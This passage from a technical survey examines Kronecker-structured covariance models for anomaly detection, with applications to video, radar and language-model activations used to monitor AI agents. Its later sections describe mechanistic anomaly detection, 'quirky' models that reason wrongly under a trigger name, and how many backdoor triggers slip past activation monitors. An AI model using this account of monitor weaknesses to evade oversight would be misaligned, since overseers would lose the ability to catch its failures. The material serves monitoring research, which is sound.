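Two applications to real data are more informative. The first used hourly temperatures at 2,800 locations for each June from 1959 to 2022, giving 64 arrays of about two million entries each. The separable maximum-likelihood estimate became unstable with five or fewer training years, while the sparse method remained stable with close to one year. The second used brain scans from 11 sites, with 392 brain regions and between 116 and 246 time points. Choosing neighbours by correlation gave the highest held-out likelihood at every site, ahead of choosing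 them at random. Activations would need the correlation version because their features have no natural distances between them.

### When the reference set contains failures

All these estimators assume that every reference case is acceptable. If some are not, the fit can hide them, an effect statisticians call *masking*. Suppose a fraction ε of the cases lies far from the others, all at the same point. Under an unrestricted covariance, these cases inflate the estimated variance in their own direction so much that each scores only about (1 − ε)/ε there, however far away the point is. With ε = 20%, that is 4, which would go unnoticed in a total score of 80 or more.

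The *matrix minimum covariance determinant* method of Mayrhofer and colleagues avoids masking by fitting the separable model to the h arrays, out of n, that give the fitted covariance the smallest determinant. Checking every subset would take too long, so the algorithm searches from random starting points:

1. Draw 500 random subsets, each with ⌊m/d + d/m⌋ + 2 arrays, just enough for a unique separable fit.
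2. Fit the model to each subset with two rounds of the flip-flop. Score all n arrays, keep the h with the lowest scores, and refit. Do this twice.
3. Take the ten fits with the smallest determinants and repeat the scoring and refitting until the chosen arrays stop changing.
4. Keep the best fit, and scale it up to correct for having discarded the most extreme arrays.
5. Refit with the h arrays and any others that score below the 97.5% chi-square quantile, and rescale.

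The refitting in steps 2 and 3 never increases the determinant, so the search always ends, though not necessarily at the best subset.

The *breakdown point* is the smallest fraction of arrays that someone would have to replace to make the estimate arbitrarily bad. With the best choice of h, it is ⌊(n − ⌊m/d + d/m⌋)/2⌋/n, which approaches 50% as n grows. For Llama arrays, the breakdown point is 18% with 200 arrays and 43.6% with 1,000.

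In *Highly robust factored principal component analysis*, Wu, Shang and colleagues (2025) compared this method with the ordinary separable fit on 1,000 simulated 4 × 10 arrays. In one test, they replaced some of the arrays with outliers in the directions of greatest variance. The table gives the average error in the covariance, relative to its true size:

| Share of outliers | Ordinary fit | Robust fit |
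|---|---|---|
| 10% | 444 | 0.1 |
| 30% | 1,328 | 0.1 |
| 49% | 2,167 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 2,211 | 20.1 |

The robust fit fails at 50%, consistent with its theoretical breakdown point of 49.9%. In a second simulation, Wu and colleagues replaced 40 of 200 arrays, each 10 × 8, with three kinds of outliers. The robust distances flagged all 40, while the ordinary distances missed some.

These outliers were extreme, generated from values between 100 and 110 in data whose largest standard deviation was about 4.5. Failures in a reference set may be much subtler, and they may closely resemble each other, like agent runs that all stop early with similar text. The method tends to select arrays that vary little, so it could keep such a cluster and discard unusual but acceptable runs.

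Llama arrays create two further problems. First, each starting subset needs 130 arrays, and if 5% of a large reference set is contaminated, only about one such subset in 790 is clean. The default 500 starts would then include a clean subset slightly less than half the time. Mayrhofer and colleagues recommend more starts when one dimension is much larger than the other. The second problem is the bias in fitted scores. With 200 arrays, the best h is 165, and the simplified calculation implies that the 35 arrays left out would average about 4.6 times the correct score even if all were acceptable. Step 5 would restore none of them, and the method would report all 35 as outliers. A designer would have to reduce the number of features or collect far more arrays before using the method.

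### Tracing an alarm to cells

To divide a score among the cells of the array, Mayrhofer and colleagues use *Shapley values*, a rule from game theory for sharing a total among contributors. In principle, the rule starts from the mean array, switches the cells to their observed values one at a time, and averages each cell's effect on the score over every possible order. For the squared Mahalanobis distance, this average has a simple formula. With Y the deviation from the mean, the contributions are

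Y ∘ (A⁻¹ Y B⁻¹),

where ∘ multiplies matching entries. They add up to D², and computing them takes about as much work as the score itself.

For the earlier example, with A = [[5, 5], [5, 6]], B = [[2, 1], [1, 3]] and Y = [[2, −2], [−2, 2]], the contributions are

```
           feature 1   feature 2
layer 1       7.04        5.28
layer 2       6.40        4.80
```

and they add up to 23.5. The main anomaly is the jump between the layers, but the method divides it almost equally between them, because either reading would be ordinary without the other. An overseer looking for the layer where something changed would learn more from the whitened array, which compares layer 2 with what layer 1 predicts and assigns it 22.4 of the 23.5.

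Contributions can also be negative. With a single feature and the same A, readings of 2 at layer 1 and 3 at layer 2 have a squared distance of 1.8, to which the first reading contributes −1.2 and the second 3. The first reading lowers the total because a 3 at layer 2 is less surprising after a 2 at layer 1 than after a 0.

Wu and colleagues plotted these contributions as heat maps for one outlier of each kind in their second simulation, and each kind produced a different pattern of cells.

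## The crowd-video study of 2014

The closest precedent for using these models on AI systems comes from surveillance video. In *Detection of Anomalous Crowd Behavior Using Spatio-Temporal Multiresolution Model*, Greenewald and Hero (2014) fitted a sum-of-products covariance to the pixels of several consecutive frames, arranged with one row per frame and one column per pixel. They flagged clips that were unlikely under the fitted covariance. They modelled the raw pixels to make few assumptions and lose no information before the fit, whereas many crowd detectors first track individuals or estimate the direction of motion at each point.

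### The videos and the model

The data were 11 videos from the University of Minnesota, filmed in three places. In each video, people walk around until everyone suddenly runs away. According to *A Survey on Deep Learning Techniques for Video Anomaly Detection* (2020), a stationary camera recorded the videos at 30 frames per second and 320 × 240 pixels, with no significant changes in lighting. Greenewald and Hero converted the videos to greyscale and cut off a strip at the top, where a label appeared when people began to run.

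They divided the frame into 64 blocks and estimated each block's covariance over eight consecutive frames. Each set of four blocks shared one covariance, so each estimate had more examples. At full resolution, a block has about 1,200 pixels, so eight frames contain 9,600 numbers and an unrestricted covariance would have 46 million free entries. *A Survey of Single-Scene Video Anomaly Detection* (Ramachandra, Jones and Vatsavai, 2020) lists 3,855 frames in the whole dataset at 15 frames per second, which implies about 700 per video at the full rate. Four blocks would then supply at most 2,800 overlapping windows of eight frames, too few for the unrestricted sample covariance to be invertible.

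Two assumptions made the problem manageable. Assuming stationarity in time leaves about 10.8 million free entries, and assuming that three Kronecker products are enough leaves about 2.2 million. Greenewald and Hero fitted the three terms, with Toeplitz time factors, by the least-squares method described earlier.

The test clips were 20 or 30 frames long, so the study extended its eight-frame model to longer sequences with an *autoregressive model*, which assumes that each frame depends on the past only through the seven frames before it. The squared distance of a long clip is then the sum of the squared distances of all its eight-frame windows, minus the sum of the squared distances of the seven-frame overlaps between successive windows.

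The paper's formula instead takes the first row of blocks in the eight-frame precision matrix and applies these weights to every frame, although they are correct only at the ends of a clip. Suppose a single pixel follows a first-order autoregressive model with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between successive frames, and it stays one standard deviation above its mean for thirty frames. The correct squared distance is 2.5, but the formula gives −117, and a squared distance cannot be negative. If the experiments used the formula as printed, their scores were not true Mahalanobis distances, though they could still separate walking from running. Anyone reusing the method should add and subtract windows instead.

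Greenewald and Hero flagged clips that scored too high or too low. They included low scores because a scene that everyone has left lies unusually close to the mean. An unusually high score in one part of the frame can cancel an unusually low one elsewhere, so for clips with ordinary overall scores, they proposed scoring equal-sized patches separately and flagging the clip if the patch scores varied too much.

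### Results

For each test clip, Greenewald and Hero fitted the model to the rest of the same video, leaving out a buffer of frames around the clip. They compared the three-term model with a regularised sample covariance that also assumed stationarity. Eight time lags, from zero to seven frames, determine this baseline, so they describe it as an eight-term sum of products. The AUROCs were:

| Thresholds chosen separately for | Three-term sum of products | Regularised sample covariance |
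|---|---|---|
| Each video | 0.9995 | 0.9989 |
| Each scene | 0.995 | 0.988 |

The three-term model cut the shortfall from a perfect score by more than half in both rows, but the absolute gain was under one percentage point, and the study gives no margin of error. The main experiment used 30-frame clips that started one frame apart, so neighbouring clips shared 29 frames and there were only 11 independent escapes. The comparison also doesn't test whether stationarity or the division into blocks helped, because both models used them.

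A second experiment compared covariances over one, four and eight frames, using 20-frame clips and one covariance for all 64 blocks. Greenewald and Hero report major gains from using several frames, but show the results only as curves. The gains make sense, because a still picture of someone running looks much like one of someone walking. Over eight frames, a runner moves much further than a walker, who covers about a third of a metre.

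They also scored small blocks of pixels to locate the anomalies. In their example frames, taken just as the escape begins, the detector marks the people who have started running but not those still walking. These frames are only illustrations, since the dataset doesn't label where in the frame an anomaly occurs.

The last test used a video of a marathon. The model classified clips of the steady flow of runners as normal, but the same clips played backwards as anomalous. Reversal leaves every frame unchanged, so the detector must have learned the direction of motion. With a constant mean, a stationary separable covariance on an ordinary pixel grid gives a clip and its reversal the same score, because its time factor stays the same when the order of the frames is reversed. The same is true of a stationary covariance of the form A ⊕ B. A sum of several products can give the two clips different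 scores, because its terms may include antisymmetric factors, as in the travelling wave.

### Why the scores are so high

Greenewald and Hero optimised the upper and lower thresholds on the same clips they used for evaluation. The labels therefore influence which scores count as suspicious, so even a score unrelated to the escapes would tend to get an AUROC above 0.5. Setting thresholds per scene instead of per video reduced the three-term model's AUROC from 0.9995 to 0.995, which they attribute to less overfitting. They do not report a result with the same thresholds for all three scenes. An overseer has to choose thresholds before seeing any failures, so the published figures are optimistic.

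The training data also included parts of the escape, so they were not a reference set of acceptable cases. Ramachandra and colleagues call this kind of problem "training-free" detection, in which the task is to find the most unusual segments of a video without any normal video to learn from. *Holistic Features For Real-Time Crowd Behaviour Anomaly Detection* (2016) instead trains on the normal period at the start and tests on the frames that follow.

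Including the escape in the training frames probably made detection harder because of masking, although the buffer would have removed some of the anomalous frames. But the procedure had an advantage that a deployed detector would lack, because the training frames came from the same recording as the test clip, with the same people and lighting. For an agent, this would be like judging a few steps of a run against the rest of that run, including later steps.

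The escapes are also easy to detect. *Real-Time Anomalous Behavior Detection and Localization in Crowded Scenes* (2015) describes the dataset as simple, with very large changes between normal and abnormal frames, and lists five earlier methods with AUROCs from 0.949 to 0.996. Its own detector reached 0.996 with an ordinary Gaussian and a Mahalanobis distance on 1,000 learned features, without Kronecker structure. Test procedures differed too much for a precise ranking, but good features with a standard covariance evidently did about as well as structured covariance on raw pixels. Ramachandra and colleagues advise against using the dataset for any formal evaluation because it has no specified frame rate, training/test split, or spatial labels.

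### A fixed grid, stationarity and smooth motion

Several properties of the videos suited the model. The camera did not move, so each pixel showed the same place throughout and had a meaningful mean and variance. The pixel statistics were stationary over time, so all pairs of frames with the same time lag could be combined. Motion was smooth, so adjacent frames were nearly the same and a few time patterns could describe most of the covariance.

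The marathon video tests only one of these properties, the fixed grid. When a crowd flows steadily in one direction, a runner at one pixel moves to a different pixel in the next frame. The strongest correlations then connect different pixels in different frames, so the covariance needs many Kronecker products.

Greenewald and Hero solved this by shifting the pixel labels with the flow, so that a runner keeps the same label from frame to frame. For a row of 100 pixels, eight frames and a flow of one pixel per frame, the shifted labels need a grid of 107 columns. Each frame fills 100 of them, and the fit ignores errors in the empty cells. They found that a small number of Kronecker products was enough only after this correction. The result comes from one video, but it shows that Kronecker structure can depend on how the designer aligns the columns between rows.

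The marathon model also used a *multiresolution model* in place of the 64-block model, which ignores correlations across the boundaries between blocks. A multiresolution model is a tree of hidden variables with the pixels at the bottom. Each hidden variable connects to several variables on the level below, so distant pixels can be correlated through the levels above them. A tree alone produces artificial block patterns, which the model corrects by adding sparse covariances within each level.

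### Radar, handwriting and other applications

Several later studies use a single Kronecker product to detect anomalies or changes. *Robust SAR STAP via Kronecker Decomposition* (Greenewald, Zelnio and Hero, 2016) uses one to find moving vehicles with an airborne radar. Echoes from the ground, called clutter, can hide a vehicle's echo. The antennas pass through almost the same points in space one after another, so they all receive the same ground echo apart from small calibration differences. The clutter covariance is therefore close to separable, with an antenna factor of rank one.

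The simulation used arrays of 3 antennas × 150 pulses. The filter removes one antenna direction and 25 pulse directions in which clutter is strong, leaving 2 × 125 = 250 of the 450 dimensions. The ground contributes little in the remaining directions, so a vehicle's echo stands out there.

With little noise and n training samples, the expected loss in signal-to-interference ratio is about 1/n for the Kronecker filter and r/n for an unstructured one, where r is the number of clutter directions. For r = 25 and n = 100, these losses are 1% and 25%. In the simulation, the clutter left by the Kronecker filter levelled off after one training sample. When 5% of the training samples contained moving targets, the Kronecker filter's detection performance hardly changed except with very few samples, while the unstructured filter lost much of its accuracy.

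The simulated clutter had a Kronecker covariance, which favoured the method, although one test added a small departure from the assumed antenna factor. For real radar recordings, Greenewald and colleagues report better contrast between vehicles and background but no AUROC, because they did not know where all the vehicles were. Their detector also relies on the known form of a moving vehicle's echo, and an overseer looking for unknown failures would not have such a template.

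Mian, Ginolhac and colleagues (2023), in *Online Change Detection in SAR Time-Series*, tested whether the covariance of a small patch of ground changes across a series of radar images. They compared the likelihood of one covariance shared by all dates with that of a separate covariance for each date. In simulations with 12 dimensions, 13 samples per image and 50 images, the Kronecker versions outperformed the unrestricted ones. They also tried the methods on 68 real images of a river delta, but could not conclude which version was better because they did not know the true changes.

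Mayrhofer and colleagues applied their robust separable estimator to a 633-frame video of a beach, treating each frame as a 128 × 160 array of pixels. The distance rose when a man walked into view and fell briefly when he went behind a tree. It had also risen before anyone appeared, mainly because of pixels along the outline of a palm tree. Wind or a slight camera movement may have caused this earlier rise, which an overseer would regard as a false alarm.

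Mayrhofer and colleagues' handwriting experiment is closer to learning from acceptable cases only. Each person completed 25 writing tasks, and 15 measurements per task, such as pen pressure and time on paper, gave a 15 × 25 array. The researchers fitted the covariance to 85 healthy people, then scored them together with 89 people with Alzheimer's disease. All 89 patients exceeded the cutoff, but so did some of the healthy people, which the researchers attribute to differences within the healthy group. They did not hold out any healthy people for testing. New cases tend to score higher than those used for the fit, so the false positive rate would probably be higher for new healthy people.

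## Do activations and agent runs fit these models?

A sum of Kronecker products suited the crowd videos because each pixel stayed in the same position and motion was smooth. For a language model, the fit depends on how the covariance among features changes from one row of the array to the next. A toy residual stream can be solved exactly, and measurements from 2025 and 2026 show where real networks differ from it.

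### A toy residual stream

As an illustration, let the stream start as a random vector whose features have covariance S, and let each layer add an independent update with covariance Q. The states after layers l and k share the start and the first min(l, k) updates, so the covariance between them is S + min(l, k) Q. For the whole array,

Σ = J ⊗ S + M ⊗ Q,

where J is an m × m matrix of ones and M has min(l, k) in row l and column k. Two Kronecker products are therefore enough for any number of layers. The toy is an unusually easy case, because all its factors are positive semidefinite, which Song and Hero showed is rarely possible in high dimensions.

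Now take two layers and two features, with S = diag(4, 1), a diagonal matrix with those entries, and Q = I:

```
covariance            precision
5  0 |  5  0          1.2   0  | -1   0
0  2 |  0  2           0   1.5 |  0  -1
-----+------          ---------+--------
5  0 |  6  0          -1    0  |  1   0
0  2 |  0  3           0   -1  |  0   1
```

This covariance is not separable, because its within-layer blocks, diag(5, 2) and diag(6, 3), are not proportional. It is not a Kronecker sum either, because its between-layer block, diag(5, 2), is not a multiple of the identity. The precision matrix is closer to a Kronecker sum, since its between-layer block is −I. It fails only because its diagonal blocks, diag(1.2, 1.5) and diag(1, 1), do not differ by a multiple of the identity.

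The table shows how much these failures matter when a feature changes from 2 to −2 between the layers. Both models are fitted by maximum likelihood with unlimited data.

| Feature that swings | True squared distance | Separable covariance | Kronecker-sum precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 16.8 | 13.4 | 16.7 |
| Feature 2 | 18.0 | 21.2 | 17.7 |

The Kronecker-sum covariance is missing because estimating it from row and column averages gives an invalid covariance matrix here, even with unlimited data. The estimated variance of feature 2 is 2 in one layer and 3 in the other, but the estimated covariance between its values in the two layers is 3.5, which implies a correlation above 1.

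With 32 layers, the separable model also does well. Its variances for the changes between layers are within 1.4% of the truth, and nearly all its error falls on the first layer, where it fits variances of 3.5 and 3.4 instead of 5 and 2. The squared distance in the toy shows why:

D² = y₁ᵀ (S + Q)⁻¹ y₁ + Σ (y_l − y_{l−1})ᵀ Q⁻¹ (y_l − y_{l−1}),

where y_l is the deviation from the mean at layer l and the sum runs from layer 2 to layer m. The 31 updates all have the same covariance Q, and only the first state differs.

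The Kronecker-sum precision did well only because Q was the identity. Its block between neighbouring layers must be a multiple of the identity, but the true block is −Q⁻¹, which has that form only if Q does. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) found that real updates are highly anisotropic, meaning they vary much more in some directions than in others. A designer who prefers a Kronecker sum should therefore fit it to the updates instead of the states. In the toy example, the updates have covariance I ⊗ Q, which every model discussed so far can represent exactly.

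### Correlated updates and layers that mix features

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, use almost the same toy model as a reference point. They summarise how similar a model's states are across layers as an effective number of distinct states. If the updates are independent and have equal covariance, this number is 2L/(L + 1) for L layers, so it stays below 2 however many layers there are. They measured 16 language models on 10,000 web passages, averaging the activations over tokens. In 15 of them the number was 20% to 44% below the reference, so their states are more alike across layers than the toy model's.

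The main reason is that real updates are correlated. Gahtan and colleagues compared consecutive updates in six models, using a measure that is 0 when two sets of activations have no covariance and 1 when they differ only in rotation and scale. The averages ranged from 0.60 to 0.85, with 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B.

This rules out independence but not a short sum of Kronecker products. If the updates have covariance G ⊗ Q, where G describes how they covary across layers, the states' covariance is still a sum of two products, with a different matrix in place of M. This also holds if each update includes a multiple of the current stream. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports this kind of alignment, with updates nearly orthogonal to the stream in the middle layers and increasingly parallel to it in later layers.

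The two-product form fails when layers treat features differently. If every layer's update has its own covariance, the array can need as many products as it has layers, or 32 for Llama. A layer that reads one feature and writes to another also adds a one-way relation like the travelling wave's. For example, if layer 2 of the toy adds feature 1 to feature 2, feature 1 at layer 1 has covariance 5 with feature 2 at layer 2, while feature 2 at layer 1 has covariance 0 with feature 1 at layer 2. We should expect some dependence of this kind. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) argues that if later layers did not use what earlier ones wrote, a network would behave more like a series of independent refinements than a deep computation.

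None of these studies estimates the full layer-by-feature covariance of a language model, but indirect evidence suggests that its shape changes with depth. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) followed the covariance of CIFAR-10 images through three kinds of image network. In every layer, the variances along successive eigenvectors fell off roughly as a power law, but the exponent drifted with depth. Under a separable covariance, the exponent would be the same in every layer.

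*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) measures how token positions covary within a prompt. In all 14 language models, this covariance was spread over many directions in early layers, concentrated in a few in the middle layers, and spread out again in later ones. Eliasof treats the features as samples and computes a separate matrix for each prompt, so the result does not directly describe covariance across prompts. It is still evidence against a three-way model that uses the same token factor for every layer.

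### Very large activations

A few activations are far larger than the rest. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced these *massive activations* through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add extreme values to a few features of a few tokens. The residual stream carries these values through the middle layers, until late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In Llama 3 8B, which has two blocks per layer, the last of the 64 blocks cancels them.

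A separable covariance cannot describe features that are very large in the middle layers and ordinary in the first and last layers while other features grow steadily. A small addition to the model may be enough to fix this. Sun and colleagues found that the affected features spike together and keep almost fixed ratios to each other, so a spike whose size varies between arrays would add roughly one Kronecker product to the covariance, ppᵀ ⊗ ssᵀ, where p marks the layers with the spike and s holds the ratios between features.

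Which tokens the detector reads may matter more. Gahtan and colleagues measured a 310-fold spike in the norm of Llama-3.1-8B's first token at layer 2, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found a similar jump for the first token of Qwen3-4B. A detector that reads only the final prompt token should mostly avoid these spikes, while one that takes the maximum over all tokens will include them. If every array contains the same spike, the mean accounts for most of it, because the spiking token's representation is nearly constant.

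### Heavy tails and mixtures of tasks

Studies disagree about how close activations are to Gaussian. *Expected Attention* (2025) describes hidden states as roughly Gaussian apart from a few outliers. *DartQuant* (2025) finds them closer to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. *RDQ* (2026) reports that 27 of the 32 layers of LLaMA-3-8B fail a normality test, although it lists six layers that pass rather than the expected five.

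*Beyond Sparse Weights* (2026) measures the size of the departure from a Gaussian, which a failed test does not show. Across three models, the median excess kurtosis of single features, a measure of tail weight that is 0 for a Gaussian, reached 0.55. The effect on a detector depends on whether extreme values occur together. If they occur independently in each feature, they average out over 131,072 entries and the score hardly changes. But if one random factor scales a whole array up or down, the standard deviation of the score is about √(0.55/3), or 43% of its mean, compared with 0.4% for Gaussian data. Scores for ordinary arrays then no longer fall in a narrow range, and their variation hides a modest anomaly.

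The designer can tell these cases apart from the spread of held-out scores. If a shared factor is responsible, dividing each array by its overall size removes it, but the detector then misses failures that change only the size. Replacing the Gaussian with a heavy-tailed distribution may not help detection. *Gauge-Fixing the Forward-Forward Objective* (2026) tested this on networks trained without backpropagation. The tails were clearly heavy, but the heavy-tailed score stayed within 0.02 AUROC of the Mahalanobis-type score.

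A reference set that mixes tasks causes a different problem, because it can give unusual readings low anomaly scores. Suppose a feature averages 3 during coding and −3 during conversation, with variance 1 in each. In an equal mixture of the two, its mean is 0 and its variance is 10. A reading of 0 then gets the lowest possible score, although it is three standard deviations from either task's mean.

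Real activations form clusters. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) modelled single layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B as mixtures of 1,000 to 32,000 Gaussian regions, each with its own centre and ten main directions of variation. Some regions covered a single word, and others covered a broad theme such as films. They trained each mixture on 100 million activations, far more than the number of whole arrays an overseer could collect from trusted runs.

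An option that needs less data is to give each task its own mean and let all tasks share one covariance. With ten tasks and 200 Llama arrays, this leaves 6,080 independent rows for estimating the feature factor instead of 6,368. This approach requires task labels for both the reference set and new cases, and it assumes that features covary the same way in every task.

### Does row 5 mean the same thing in every run?

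Layer 5 applies the same weights to every input, so row 5 of a layer array always has the same meaning. But token 5 may be a noun in one response and a bracket in another, and an agent's fifth step may be a search in one run and an edit in the next. Averaging over rows like these adds the differences between kinds of token or step to the covariance, just as mixing tasks adds the differences between tasks.

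*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that correlations between activations depend on the position in the text as well as on the distance between tokens. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations also grew steadily with position. Stationarity would make the exact row less important, since only the distance between rows would matter. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) makes an assumption of this kind when it derives correlations between tokens.

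Separability also requires every feature to stay correlated over the same number of rows, but *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) learns a separate timescale for each feature of a language model. If some features follow the topic and others follow the current word, a single row factor cannot describe both. A sum of products can describe them by using one product for each group of features that share a timescale.

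One remedy is *alignment*, which matches rows by their role instead of their number. The designer could compare first steps with first steps, final steps with final steps, and edits with edits. More flexible methods stretch or compress each run to match a template, but they can hide failures. If an agent repeats the same step ten times, the method may compress the repetitions into one.

Runs also differ in length. One can treat a five-step run as a thirty-step run with 25 missing rows. If the full run has a separable covariance A ⊗ B, the observed rows have covariance A_o ⊗ B, where A_o is the block of A for those rows. Kronecker-sum covariances and sums of Kronecker products also keep their form when rows are missing. A Kronecker-sum precision generally does not, so if it is fitted to thirty-step runs, the precision it implies for five-step runs is generally not a Kronecker sum.

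Lu, Andrews and Browne (2026), in *An efficient EM algorithm for both element-wise and structural missingness*, adapt maximum likelihood to arrays with gaps. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the missing entries from the observed ones and updating the factors, with a correction for the uncertainty of the estimates. Scattered gaps break the Kronecker structure of the observed entries and make exact calculations expensive. When whole rows are missing, the update for the feature factor reduces to

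B = (1/N) Σ Y_oᵀ A_o⁻¹ Y_o,

where Y_o holds the observed rows of each run and N is the total number of observed rows. Filling the gaps with zeros would instead teach the model that late steps hardly vary.

The method assumes that entries are *missing at random*, which means that, given the observed entries, whether an entry is missing does not depend on its value. This is doubtful for agents, because a run may end for a reason the array does not record. The method also ignores a run's length, although most of the failures Naagarajan and Streif collected were runs that stopped too early. The designer can account for length by adding −2 log P(length) to the score. If 2% of acceptable runs have three steps, a three-step run gets an extra 7.8 points. Before adding this term, the designer must standardise the distance for each length, because the distance over 30 steps is normally six times the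 distance over five.

An autoregressive model, like the one for long video clips, does not need fixed rows because it scores the errors in predicting each step from earlier ones. There is evidence that activations are predictable in this way, at least from token to token. Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in an activation. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, earlier features helped reconstruct later activations, but not when the training text was shuffled.

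Agent steps are fewer and further apart. Sixty-four runs of thirty steps contain 1,856 transitions, but predicting one feature from all 4,096 features of the previous step takes 4,096 coefficients. The designer would have to restrict the model, for instance by predicting each feature only from its own previous value. If all features share one coefficient and the errors keep the same covariance pattern, the model is separable again.

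### Testing separability

Sung and Hoff (2026), in *Testing Separability of High-Dimensional Covariance Matrices*, developed a test for arrays with more entries than there are samples. The usual likelihood-ratio test would need at least 131,072 Llama arrays. Theirs needs 129 if the mean is known, and it builds on the core introduced earlier, which equals the identity exactly when a covariance is separable. Their most powerful version works as follows:

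1. Fit a separable covariance to the n arrays, and whiten the sample covariance with its factors to get the sample core.
2. Compute T, which is the sum of the squared entries of the sample core divided by md, minus 1.
3. Simulate 1,000 datasets of the same size from independent standard normal numbers, and compute T for each in the same way.
4. Reject separability at the 5% level if the real T exceeds 95% of the simulated ones.

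The simulation does not need the true A and B, because whitening removes their effect on T. If the core is written as a sum of Kronecker products, T is also the combined squared size of the terms after the first, relative to the first. The designer can compute T from inner products between whitened arrays, without forming the full matrix.

Sung and Hoff tried the test on 144 to 1,024 simulated arrays with up to 4,096 entries each. It detected moderate departures from separability almost every time, while an existing test that also works in high dimensions usually missed them. Llama arrays are far outside this range, with 131,072 entries and one side 128 times as long as the other. The simulated threshold would still be valid for Gaussian data, but the test's power at this size is unknown.

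Heavy tails are a more immediate concern. For 1,000 Gaussian arrays of 32 layers and 64 combined features, with a separable covariance, T is about 2.05 and varies by only a few thousandths. If a shared factor gives each entry an excess kurtosis of 0.55, T rises to about 2.4, and the test rejects separability because of the tails, even though the covariance is still separable. The designer should therefore remove differences in overall size first, or simulate data with similar tails.

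The separable model may still be a good basis for a detector even if a test correctly rejects it. The 32-layer toy is not separable, and the test would reject separability given enough arrays, but the fitted variances of the toy's updates are almost exactly right.

### Comparing the models at equal sample size

A practitioner can answer the practical question by fitting every model to the same arrays and comparing them on new ones. The candidates should include separate variances for each entry, a separable covariance, two Kronecker products, both Kronecker sums, and core shrinkage. Fitting the Kronecker sums to updates as well as states would test the lesson of the toy. The comparison has four steps:

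1. Reduce the features in the same way for every model, for example to 256 combinations chosen without using any failures. Divide the acceptable arrays into fitting, tuning and test sets, keeping runs of the same task together so that near-copies do not end up on both sides.
2. Fit each model to the same n arrays, and repeat for several values of n, such as 150, 300, 600 and 1,200. Use the tuning set to choose the amount of shrinkage and set the alarm threshold.
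3. Compute the average log-likelihood of the acceptable test arrays, −½(D² + log det Σ + md log 2π).
4. Score the failures, and report the AUROC and the share caught at a fixed false positive rate.

The determinant in step 3 prevents a model from scoring well just by overestimating every variance, which makes all distances small. It is quick to compute for Kronecker models. For a separable covariance, log det Σ is d log det A + m log det B, and for a Kronecker sum it is the sum of log(λᵢ + μⱼ), with a minus sign for the precision form. Replacing all but the first state with updates keeps the likelihoods comparable, because this transformation has determinant 1. In the two-layer toy with unlimited data, the separable model falls short of the true log-likelihood by 0.052 per array and the Kronecker-sum precision by 0.016, so the two models rank in the same order as in the table of distances.

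Equal n matters because the ranking can change with the size of the reference set. A model with few parameters may perform best at 150 arrays, but at 1,200 a richer model may have enough data to outperform it. The number of failures also limits how precisely the models can be compared. With 100 failures and 200 acceptable test arrays, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.03. Scoring the same cases with every model and resampling whole runs gives a more precise estimate of the difference between two models.

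The model with the highest likelihood may not detect the most failures, because likelihood measures how well a model describes acceptable arrays in all directions, while detection depends on the directions in which failures differ from them. An overseer with no known failures has to choose a model by likelihood alone. If some failures are available and a model with separate variances and no correlations catches as many of them as the Kronecker models do, the correlations are not worth estimating at that sample size.

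## What simpler covariance detectors achieve on model activations

No published study appears to have run this comparison on model activations, or to have fitted any Kronecker-structured covariance to them. Five studies have fitted simpler covariances, each to a reduced version of the layer-by-feature array:

| Study | What it keeps of each case | Covariance | Reference set | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
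| Mallen and colleagues | One probe output per layer | Full, across layers | Up to 4,000 easy questions | Average AUROC of 0.95 with the best probes |
| Johnston and colleagues | All features, one layer at a time | Full, across features | Easiest quarter of the questions | Average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama |
| Min and colleagues | The change at every layer | Variances only for features, shrunken covariance for layer scores | 200 clean inputs | 0.7% to 4.2% of backdoor triggers get through, with 12.5% to 15.7% false positives |
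| Feng and colleagues | All features of the final layer | Full, across features | Safe part of 85,164 conversations | Average recall on new kinds of failure rises from 31.3% to 38.1% at 1% false positives |
| *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* | All features of one later layer | Full, with a constant added to the diagonal | About 165,000 safe responses | Average AUROC of 0.89 |

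Of the five studies, only Mallen et al. and Min et al. model how layers covary, and both first reduce each layer to a single number. None estimates how a feature at one layer covaries with a feature at another, which a Kronecker model would add.

### Quirky models and mechanistic anomaly detection

A language model can give an acceptable answer for a bad reason, for example because it relies on a rule of thumb that its trainers never noticed. *Mechanistic anomaly detection*, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, looks for such cases in the model's internal activity. The overseer only has to detect when the model reaches an answer in an unusual way, and doesn't need to understand how it reaches its answers.

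The "quirky" models described earlier are useful for testing detectors because the experimenter knows which prompts trigger the faulty reasoning. In the addition task, the model answers "true" for Bob when the first digit of the sum is one too high. Mallen and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to one probe output per layer and reached an average AUROC of 0.95 over 11 datasets for the best two of seven kinds of probe. The weakest results, between 0.69 and 0.90, came from three datasets on which the models behaved much the same for Bob as for Alice.

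In this test, every reference prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous prompt contained Bob, so a detector could do well just by reacting to an unfamiliar name. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for each role. Their reference set contained four Alice-like names, and their test set contained the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names, so every name in the test was new. With Mistral 7B and a Mahalanobis detector, this change raised the AUROC only on modular addition and lowered it by a large amount on many other datasets.

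They then compared several detectors that learn from trusted data only. The table shows the average AUROC for some of them:

| What the detector measures | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
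| Sparse autoencoder | Distance using variances only | – | 0.729 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Number of directions never active in the reference set | – | 0.737 |

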